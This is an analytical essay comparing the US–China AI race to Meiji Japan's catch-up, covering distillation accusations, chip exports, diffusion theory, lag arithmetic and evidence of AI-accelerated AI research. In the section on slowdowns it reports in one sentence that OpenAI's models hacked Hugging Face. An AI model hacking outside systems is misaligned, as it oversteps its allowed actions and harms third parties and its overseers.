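### The accusations and the answers

The complaints go back at least to 2024. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reports that Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. In February 2026 OpenAI wrote to a US House committee about what it called DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI said in the letter that Chinese firms were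 using intermediaries to get around access restrictions and that their training methods had become more elaborate than copying the model's reasoning.

Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June it told two senators that Alibaba had conducted 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*.

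On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency also issued an advisory, which named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the advisory said these companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

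None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Tom's Hardware wrote in November that several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress. The Chinese government has rejected the American claims and promised "countermeasures" if Washington uses them to hold back Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The article also mentions the common retort that American companies trained their own models on pirated books and other people's web pages, and cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used a Moonshot model, among others, to produce early training data.

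The accusers have an interest in the matter. Anthropic has long supported limits on chip exports to China, and a Chinese commentary from Fudan University (2026) notes that the company used its February announcement to argue for them. But Toner (2026), a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, also told a Senate committee that there was strong evidence of Chinese companies distilling American models.

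How much distillation contributes to Chinese models is much less clear. The disclosures do not measure it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens (an assumed figure), they came to 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model of 2024 on 14.8 trillion, more than 400 times as many. But the exchanges could still be important, because worked solutions to hard problems are much scarcer than ordinary internet text. Such solutions matter most in post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and follow instructions. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate that post-training took about 5 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute (the processing power used to train and run AI models) in early 2024 and would take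 55 percent by late 2026.

Leaders can limit distillation but probably cannot stop it. They can close suspicious accounts and hide the model's reasoning, and Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026. DeepSeek was reportedly having trouble with such measures by November. But followers can also buy records of other people's conversations through legitimate accounts. US export controls do not cover distillation, according to Fortune (2026). The White House promised in the spring to fight it, but Uren (2026) doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that the plan would worry China's labs.

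### Researchers who change employers

Published papers leave out much of the tacit knowledge needed to train a large model, such as which experiments are worth running and what to do when a training run goes wrong. Followers can get it by hiring people who have done the work. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, for example, and by November 2026 it had the highest-scoring public model on the Artificial Analysis index. California, where both companies are based, does not enforce contracts that forbid people to join a competitor, though employers there can still protect trade secrets.

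Fewer people move from American to Chinese companies. Some prominent researchers have returned, including Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist at the internet company Tencent. But Qian cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 of them were still at American institutions. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025.

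Meiji Japan attracted foreign experts with high pay, but Qian puts pay at Chinese labs at roughly an eighth of the American level. Researchers in China also have fewer chips to test their ideas. China is therefore in a much weaker position than Japan was to hire a leader's experts, although it trains many more of its own. People of Chinese origin made up more than a third of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025.

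Governments can restrict the movement of staff through visas and licensing rules. Since October 2022, for example, the United States has required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. For people who build AI models, pay and working conditions still seem to matter more than any ban in deciding where to work.

### Buying and renting chips

Chips are the closest thing in AI to Japan's battleships. Nvidia, an American company, designs the most sought-after ones, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that the supply is unequal. Elon Musk's company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, though Epoch calls this figure speculative. Moonshot used about 6 × 10²⁴, roughly an eightieth as many, to train Kimi K2.5, which scored slightly higher half a year later. If the ratio is even roughly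 right, a follower can match a leader's earlier result with far less compute, using better methods and perhaps distillation.

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a powerful older Nvidia chip. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) sets out the rules that followed in January:

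- The US government would judge each application separately, where it had previously presumed refusal.
- China could receive no more than half as many chips as Nvidia shipped to American customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and they paid a 25 percent tariff on the way.
- Sales could not reduce the supply for American buyers, and Chinese buyers had to pass compliance checks.

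Washington approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Each could buy up to 75,000, but by May none had arrived, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Beijing had advised the companies against buying because it wanted them to use Chinese chips and reportedly worried that chips passing through American territory might contain hidden weaknesses.

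Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, and several large internet companies received about 10,000 H200s each. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, awaiting Beijing's permission. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China but gave no reason.

Chinese companies could also rent chips remotely in data centres elsewhere in Asia. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that on 16 November the US government moved to block this by restricting sales to foreign data centres that plan to give Chinese companies remote access. Z.ai had already delayed releases because it could get less computing power, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware. Renting chips gives a company less control than Japan had over the warship *Mikasa*, which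 Britain could not disable after delivering her.

### Chips made in China

The rest of China's supply has to come from its own industry, led by Huawei. DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's programming system to Huawei's. This takes work, because much of the world's AI software was written for Nvidia. Tom's Hardware compares Huawei's coming chip with Nvidia's newest:

| | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Nvidia Rubin R200 |
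|---|---|---|
| Low-precision operations per second | 2 quadrillion | 35 to 50 quadrillion |
| Memory | 144 gigabytes | 288 gigabytes |
| Data moved to and from memory per second | 4 terabytes | 19 to 22 terabytes |

On the first measure, Huawei would need about 17 to 25 chips to equal one of Nvidia's. China has plenty of electricity to run them but struggles to make enough of them. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government has not let it sell them to China. In this respect China resembles Japan in 1904, which could build small cruisers but not battleships. China has an advantage over Meiji Japan because it can already produce usable chips in quantity, so an embargo slows its companies without stopping them.

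### Why Nvidia wanted to sell

Nvidia's motive for selling to China was much like that of the shipyards that armed Japan. China once supplied at least a fifth of the company's data-centre revenue, according to dpa-AFX's *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, thought the Chinese market could reach $50 billion and argued that keeping American chips out would help Chinese competitors grow.

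Some American officials accepted a version of that argument. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that they hoped limited sales would slow China's efforts to make its own chips, while the newest designs would still be withheld. Britain had let its yards sell Japan their best battleships partly because the ships would help contain Russia. Washington regards China itself as the main rival, so it has no similar reason to let China buy the best chips.

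Because shipyards in several countries competed, Japan could also buy elsewhere if one refused to sell. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has no foreign supplier of equal quality outside American control. Nvidia can also afford to lose the business. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), the investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November rules could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in revenue the next year, but the company expected no loss because other customers were waiting for chips.

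### Money, and a follower in Europe

Chinese AI companies cannot rely on American investors as Japan did during its war with Russia. Since January 2025 a US Treasury rule has banned some American investments in Chinese AI and chip companies and required investors to report others. But Z.ai and MiniMax sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and the Chinese government helps fund the country's chipmakers.

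Earning the money back is harder. Bloomberg Intelligence reports that China has more than 1,100 language models and that their makers are in a price war. It thinks the industry may stay unprofitable until 2030. Distillation could hurt the leaders' finances too. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings, told Fortune that the Alibaba affair might make investors doubt whether Anthropic can stay profitable if others can copy its models cheaply.

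The French company Mistral has most of the access that Chinese companies lack. Former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded it in Paris in 2023, bringing what they had learned there. It can buy Nvidia's newest chips, and in 2025 it announced a data centre near Paris with 18,000 of them. That September it raised €1.7 billion, most of it from ASML. It also publishes the weights of many of its models.

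Yet Chinese companies, with worse access to chips and foreign capital, had the best open-weight models in November 2026. Mistral's €1.7 billion was a large sum for a European start-up, but American companies have invested hundreds of billions of dollars in AI. A follower with access to the leaders' suppliers can still buy only what it can afford. Japan, for example, paid for most of its fleet with China's indemnity.

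## Whether an AI follower can close the gap in time

A lag of four to nine months is much shorter than the fifty years Ōkubo estimated in 1872, but AI improves much faster than steam engines or battleships did, so a follower can fall a long way behind in a few months. Whether it can close the gap depends on how quickly the leaders move, and whether it needs to depends on what they could do with their lead. These questions concern rival states and companies. Japan's rise has little bearing on the separate worry that AI systems might outperform people and escape their control, because the two sides in 1904 were people of similar abilities.

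### Why followers may catch up

Copying usually costs less than inventing. In 1981 the economist Edwin Mansfield and two colleagues compared 48 new products with their imitations. On average, the imitation cost about 65 percent as much to develop as the original and took about 70 percent as long.

In AI the saving can be larger, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that this compute falls by two-thirds each year. A follower that knew the latest methods would therefore need about 69 percent of the compute the leader had used for the same result four months earlier, and a third of what the leader had used a year earlier. Other estimates cited in the paper are as high as a tenfold fall each year.

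The saving applies only to methods that reach followers through papers, departing staff or distillation. It may also be smaller for those with few chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that methods have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs, but only 1.5-fold for small ones.

A follower may not need to match the leader. Japan matched only the force that Russia could bring to Manchuria and the surrounding seas, not Russia's whole strength. A state that trails in AI could likewise aim for enough capability to deter an attack, for example by being able to disable the attacker's computer networks in return. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, and the Americans did not use those years to stop it. After that, a lead in the number of bombs mattered much less than the monopoly had.

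This argument assumes that improving the important capabilities adds little beyond some threshold. That may be wrong for AI. A leader with much better models might find and fix the weaknesses in its own networks before the follower could exploit them, leaving the follower with no way to deter it.

### Ding's argument about diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks governments worry too much about being first. In a 2022 Stanford HAI interview, *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race*, he argues that economic leadership goes to the country that spreads a new technology most widely. His theory concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which are useful in most parts of an economy.

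One of Ding's examples is puddling, a British process of the 1780s for making cheap wrought iron. Iron goods never made up a large share of British exports, and the process did little for growth until about 1815, when manufacturers had begun to use iron machinery in many industries. Another is machine tools. Between 1870 and 1914 Britain, France and Germany had stronger science than the United States and made very sophisticated tools, but American factories adopted such tools more widely. Ding attributes this to how each country trained engineers. Britain trained too few, and Germany trained many but taught them theory that had little connection with industry. The United States founded colleges in every state to teach the mechanical arts.

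Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) also covers Japan in the 1980s. Japanese firms led in consumer electronics, but computers spread faster through the American economy, and Japan did not overtake it. Ding expects AI to spread slowly too, and it may take four decades to raise national productivity much. If he is right, a lag of four months is less than 1 percent of that time.

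*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025), by Drezner, Wei and colleagues, is a debate between Ding and five reviewers of his book. Daniel Drezner objects that Ding's theory identifies general-purpose technologies only in hindsight, and that few politicians will plan for a result decades away. Ding replies that researchers can spot such technologies early, for instance by counting how many kinds of patent use a technology's vocabulary. He adds that governments can at least avoid mistakes, such as turning away Chinese students who would have become engineers in America.

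David Kang argues more simply that Japan failed to overtake the United States because it had too few people. China has four times America's population, so its economy would match America's at only a quarter of the income per head. Ding answers that power depends on efficiency as well as size. In the early 1990s, Japan's total output reached 71 percent of America's and its output per head about 85 percent. China's total output is now around 65 percent of America's. Japan was therefore a real challenger, though its smaller population still explains why overtaking the United States was so hard.

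Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers and can help to spread itself. In Ding's history, engineers were the scarce input and took decades to train. If AI systems could do much of their work, a country might need far fewer engineers, which would shorten the delay and reduce the advantage of having a large skilled workforce.

Ding's theory is also about economic leadership, not military victory. Japan beat Russia when modern methods had reached its navy but not yet most of its economy. His argument should therefore reassure a follower about its long-term growth more than about its safety over the next few years.

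### What a four-month lag is worth

A common measure of AI ability is task length, meaning the longest task a model completes about half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. If task length doubles at a steady rate, the gap between leader and follower is:

gap = 2^(lag / doubling time)

By recent estimates, the length of tasks AI can handle doubles roughly every four months, so a follower four months behind can handle tasks half as long as the leader can. If AI began to speed up its own development and task length doubled every month, the same four-month lag would be a 16-fold gap.

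| Task length doubles every | Gap with a 4-month lag | Gap with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2-fold | 3.4-fold |
| 2 months | 4-fold | 11-fold |
| 1 month | 16-fold | 128-fold |

Suppose the follower's best model can do a job that takes a person eight hours. With a 4-month lag, the leader's model can do two days' work in the top row of the table and more than three weeks' work in the bottom row.

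The table assumes that ability grows smoothly, that task length captures the abilities that matter, and that the follower always stays the same number of months behind. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because it means that whatever speeds up the leader speeds up the follower just as much a few months later. Suppose the follower is four months behind and both double their task length every four months. Then the leader finds a way to double every two months, while the follower carries on as before. After a year, the gap has grown from 2-fold to 16-fold, and the lag from four months to eight.

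A 16-fold gap in task length does not mean a 16-fold gap in power, because a follower's model might still find the flaws in a rival's software, though more slowly or with more human help. But a gap that large makes it more likely that the leader can do something important that the follower cannot do at all.

### Evidence that AI speeds up AI research

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much of its research its Claude models do. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the figures use a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

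The method has an obvious weakness: Claude helped assess its own role. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records and staff messages. Claude then studied how staff carried them out, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. Anthropic also reported that Claude did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas measured.

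Claude's share of the work also does not translate directly into speed. If Claude finished its 26 percent instantly and people did the rest at the old pace, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The actual speedup could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because supervising it takes time.

In a later inquiry, the non-profit METR, which devised the task-length measure, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic with access to internal test scores, training data and staff. It found that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. RSI means recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. The comparison period was March 2024 to October 2025, according to Globaia. The finding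 covers well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to test.

METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. Its best guess was that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. If so, Anthropic would be improving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI and 2 times with it. But Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind this estimate from the public version, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment.

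The result also depends on which models and tests are counted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi points out that data from public models alone could show a single jump with the Mythos model and no lasting change in pace. The acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Todd noticed a similar problem earlier in the year in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Outside estimates put Mythos on the existing trend of Epoch AI's index, but Anthropic's own index showed about six months of progress in two months.

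A lag calculated from release dates may therefore hide part of any acceleration. But the METR inquiry covered only Anthropic, so it does not show whether other leaders have sped up as much, or whether a Chinese company using its own models for research gets the same benefit.

### Can the speed-up sustain itself?

A faster pace is not yet a runaway one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, says of full recursive self-improvement that "we are not there yet" and that it is not inevitable. Cunningham and colleagues ask what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating with no increase in human researchers or computing power. In their model this requires:

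return to research × effect of AI ability on research × effect of better methods on AI ability > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because in recent years methods have improved about as fast as research effort has grown. They measure ability in points on Epoch AI's index and put the effect of better methods at 6.5. Acceleration would then sustain itself if each extra point raised research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

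To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff have reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, compounded, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4.

Nine percent is about 0.6 of the 15 percent the model requires. Each 1 percent improvement in methods would eventually bring another 0.6 percent, which would bring another 0.36 percent, and so on, for a total approaching 2.5 percent. A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself could still more than double the gains from research, so METR's finding of a doubled pace does not contradict the model.

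Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They cite a survey in which technical workers put their gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times. Not all of those workers were AI researchers, but if their answers applied to Anthropic over the same 16 points, each point would add only 2 to 4 percent. The loop would then have to be 3.5 to 7 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, puts the shortfall at 5 to 10 times, but says he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

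The loop in which AI helps improve AI is probably getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), two of the nine economists behind the model wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and called their numbers a first draft.

A shortage of computing power could also stop it, because researchers need chips to test their ideas and more ideas do not bring more chips. AI may also improve only some parts of the work. Suppose a training run uses half its compute on one process and half on another. If AI eliminated the compute needed for the first but could not improve the second, the run would use half as much compute, and then the gains would stop. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares today's AI agents to robots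 that pick only the low-hanging fruit.

A spurt in the leader's progress is much less dangerous for a follower if it stalls than if it continues. The gap widens during the spurt, but once the leader slows, the follower can make the same advances with less effort because others have shown where to look.

### How a lead could become permanent

If AI ability grows at a steady percentage rate and the follower stays equally far behind in time, the ratio of the leader's ability to the follower's stays constant. If the growth rate keeps rising, that ratio increases even with the same lag.

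An invented formula shows how a fixed lag in time can become a growing gap in ability. Let ability equal 100 divided by the number of months left until some date when growth would become infinite. With 12 months left, the leader's ability is 8.3 and that of a follower four months behind is 6.25, so the leader is ahead by a third. With one month left, the leader has 100 and the follower 20, a fivefold gap. No real quantity becomes infinite, but a few months of such growth might be enough to put the leader far ahead. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that this kind of growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest, and that growth can be faster than exponential without heading for infinity. The length of each round of the feedback loop matters greatly, so a company that takes longer to train and test each model would fall behind a faster one.

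Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, expects companies to run thousands or millions of AI researchers at once. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, he thinks fewer than a hundred people now drive the biggest advances. He has argued that one country could outgrow the rest of the world in this way without conquering anyone. That country would have to keep its methods and chips from spreading, or other countries would start growing faster too. Past industrial leads have not usually lasted. Britain led the world in manufacturing for most of the nineteenth century before the United States overtook it.

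A leader could also use a temporary advantage before its rival caught up. Japan, though the follower, attacked Russia in 1904 partly because its strength in East Asia would not last. A leader in AI might reason the same way and break into the follower's data centres, or threaten to. It would need to be confident that it was ahead, that its advantage would work in practice, and that the follower could not retaliate with the weapons it already had. China has nuclear weapons, and a lead in AI would not remove that threat unless it made them easy to find or disable. A long lag is far more dangerous for a state without nuclear weapons.

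### How much one success proves

The political scientist Allan Dafoe argues that military and economic competition pushes societies to adopt the technologies that win, whatever their members would prefer, because societies that refuse lose ground. Meiji Japan fits this account well. Within a few years, men who had wanted to expel the foreigners were sending students abroad to learn from them. But other countries faced the same pressure, and most of their modernization programmes failed.

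Egypt began industrializing before Japan. Muhammad Ali, who governed it from 1805 for the Ottoman sultan, conscripted farmers, built cotton mills and arsenals, hired French instructors, sent students to Paris and founded a school for translators. His army beat the sultan's in 1832 and 1839. In 1840 Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia intervened, and British ships bombarded his positions on the Syrian coast. He had to give up Syria and cut his army to 18,000 men. A commercial treaty between Britain and the sultan had already banned the state monopolies that financed his factories, and most of the factories declined. His successors borrowed heavily in Europe, and Britain occupied the country in 1882.

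The Ottoman Empire also reformed its army, laws, schools and taxes from the 1820s. In the 1860s and 1870s it bought one of the largest fleets of ironclads in Europe. But it paid for much of this with foreign loans, partly defaulted in 1875 and lost a war to Russia in 1878. Afterwards its ships spent most of their time in harbour. China had also bought battleships, but it lost the war with Japan that began in 1894.

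Counting these three programmes and Japan's, one in four succeeded, but a sample this small proves very little. If the four were random draws, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 1 percent to 80 percent. They were not random or independent, since Japan's victory over China was part of China's failure. The count also depends on the definition of success. Siam, now Thailand, kept its independence without industrializing much, while South Korea and Taiwan caught up economically in the twentieth century under American protection.

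Of the three failures, Egypt's shows most plainly that leading countries sometimes act in time to stop a follower. The European powers intervened against Muhammad Ali's programme but never against Japan's in the same way. American limits on China's access to chips are a milder attempt to hold back a follower, and China's government is far stronger than any of the three that failed. It controls its own taxes, and the country has a large domestic market and trains more engineers than any other.

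Among companies, followers have done better. Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI, which is six years older, on a leading index. But Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and it could buy the best chips. Its success shows that a follower can overtake the leader when both have similar access to expertise and chips, but not that it can catch up without that access.

### What happens when leaders slow down

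In June 2026 Anthropic called for the world to have the option to slow or pause the development of frontier models. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* suggests that any market leader would want its competitors to stop trying to catch up, but considers Anthropic's leaders sincere. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a wider slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also urged a slower pace. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that President Trump dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax". OpenAI had already paused some training after its models hacked the company Hugging Face.

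A leader's pause helps a follower only if the follower keeps going. A two-week pause would close about an eighth of a four-month gap if the leader made no progress during it. The gap would shrink less if the leader stopped training new models but kept using its existing ones for research. A follower that relies on distillation would also gain less, because it would soon have learned all it could from the leader's latest public model.

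If everyone slows down together, the lag in months may stay the same while the gap in ability shrinks. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every eight months instead of every four, a follower four months behind would face a 1.4-fold gap instead of a 2-fold one. A leader would also have less chance to gain a decisive advantage before others caught up. To agree on a common pace, companies would need a way to measure it. In November, at about the same time as it released two new models, OpenAI published how well its models had predicted text over the years and proposed this as a measure of pace, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

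Japan was once the follower in such an agreement, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Britain, the United States and Japan stopped building new capital ships for ten years, with few exceptions, and fixed their battleship tonnage at a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3. Many Japanese officers resented the lower figure, but the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted it because he thought Japan could not afford a building race with the United States and would end up further behind if it tried. In 1934 a government with different expectations announced that Japan would leave the treaty. A trailing country's interest in a joint AI slowdown probably depends on a similar forecast. A pause would protect a country that expects feedback to widen the leaders' advantage, but it would hold back one that expects to catch up within a year or two.
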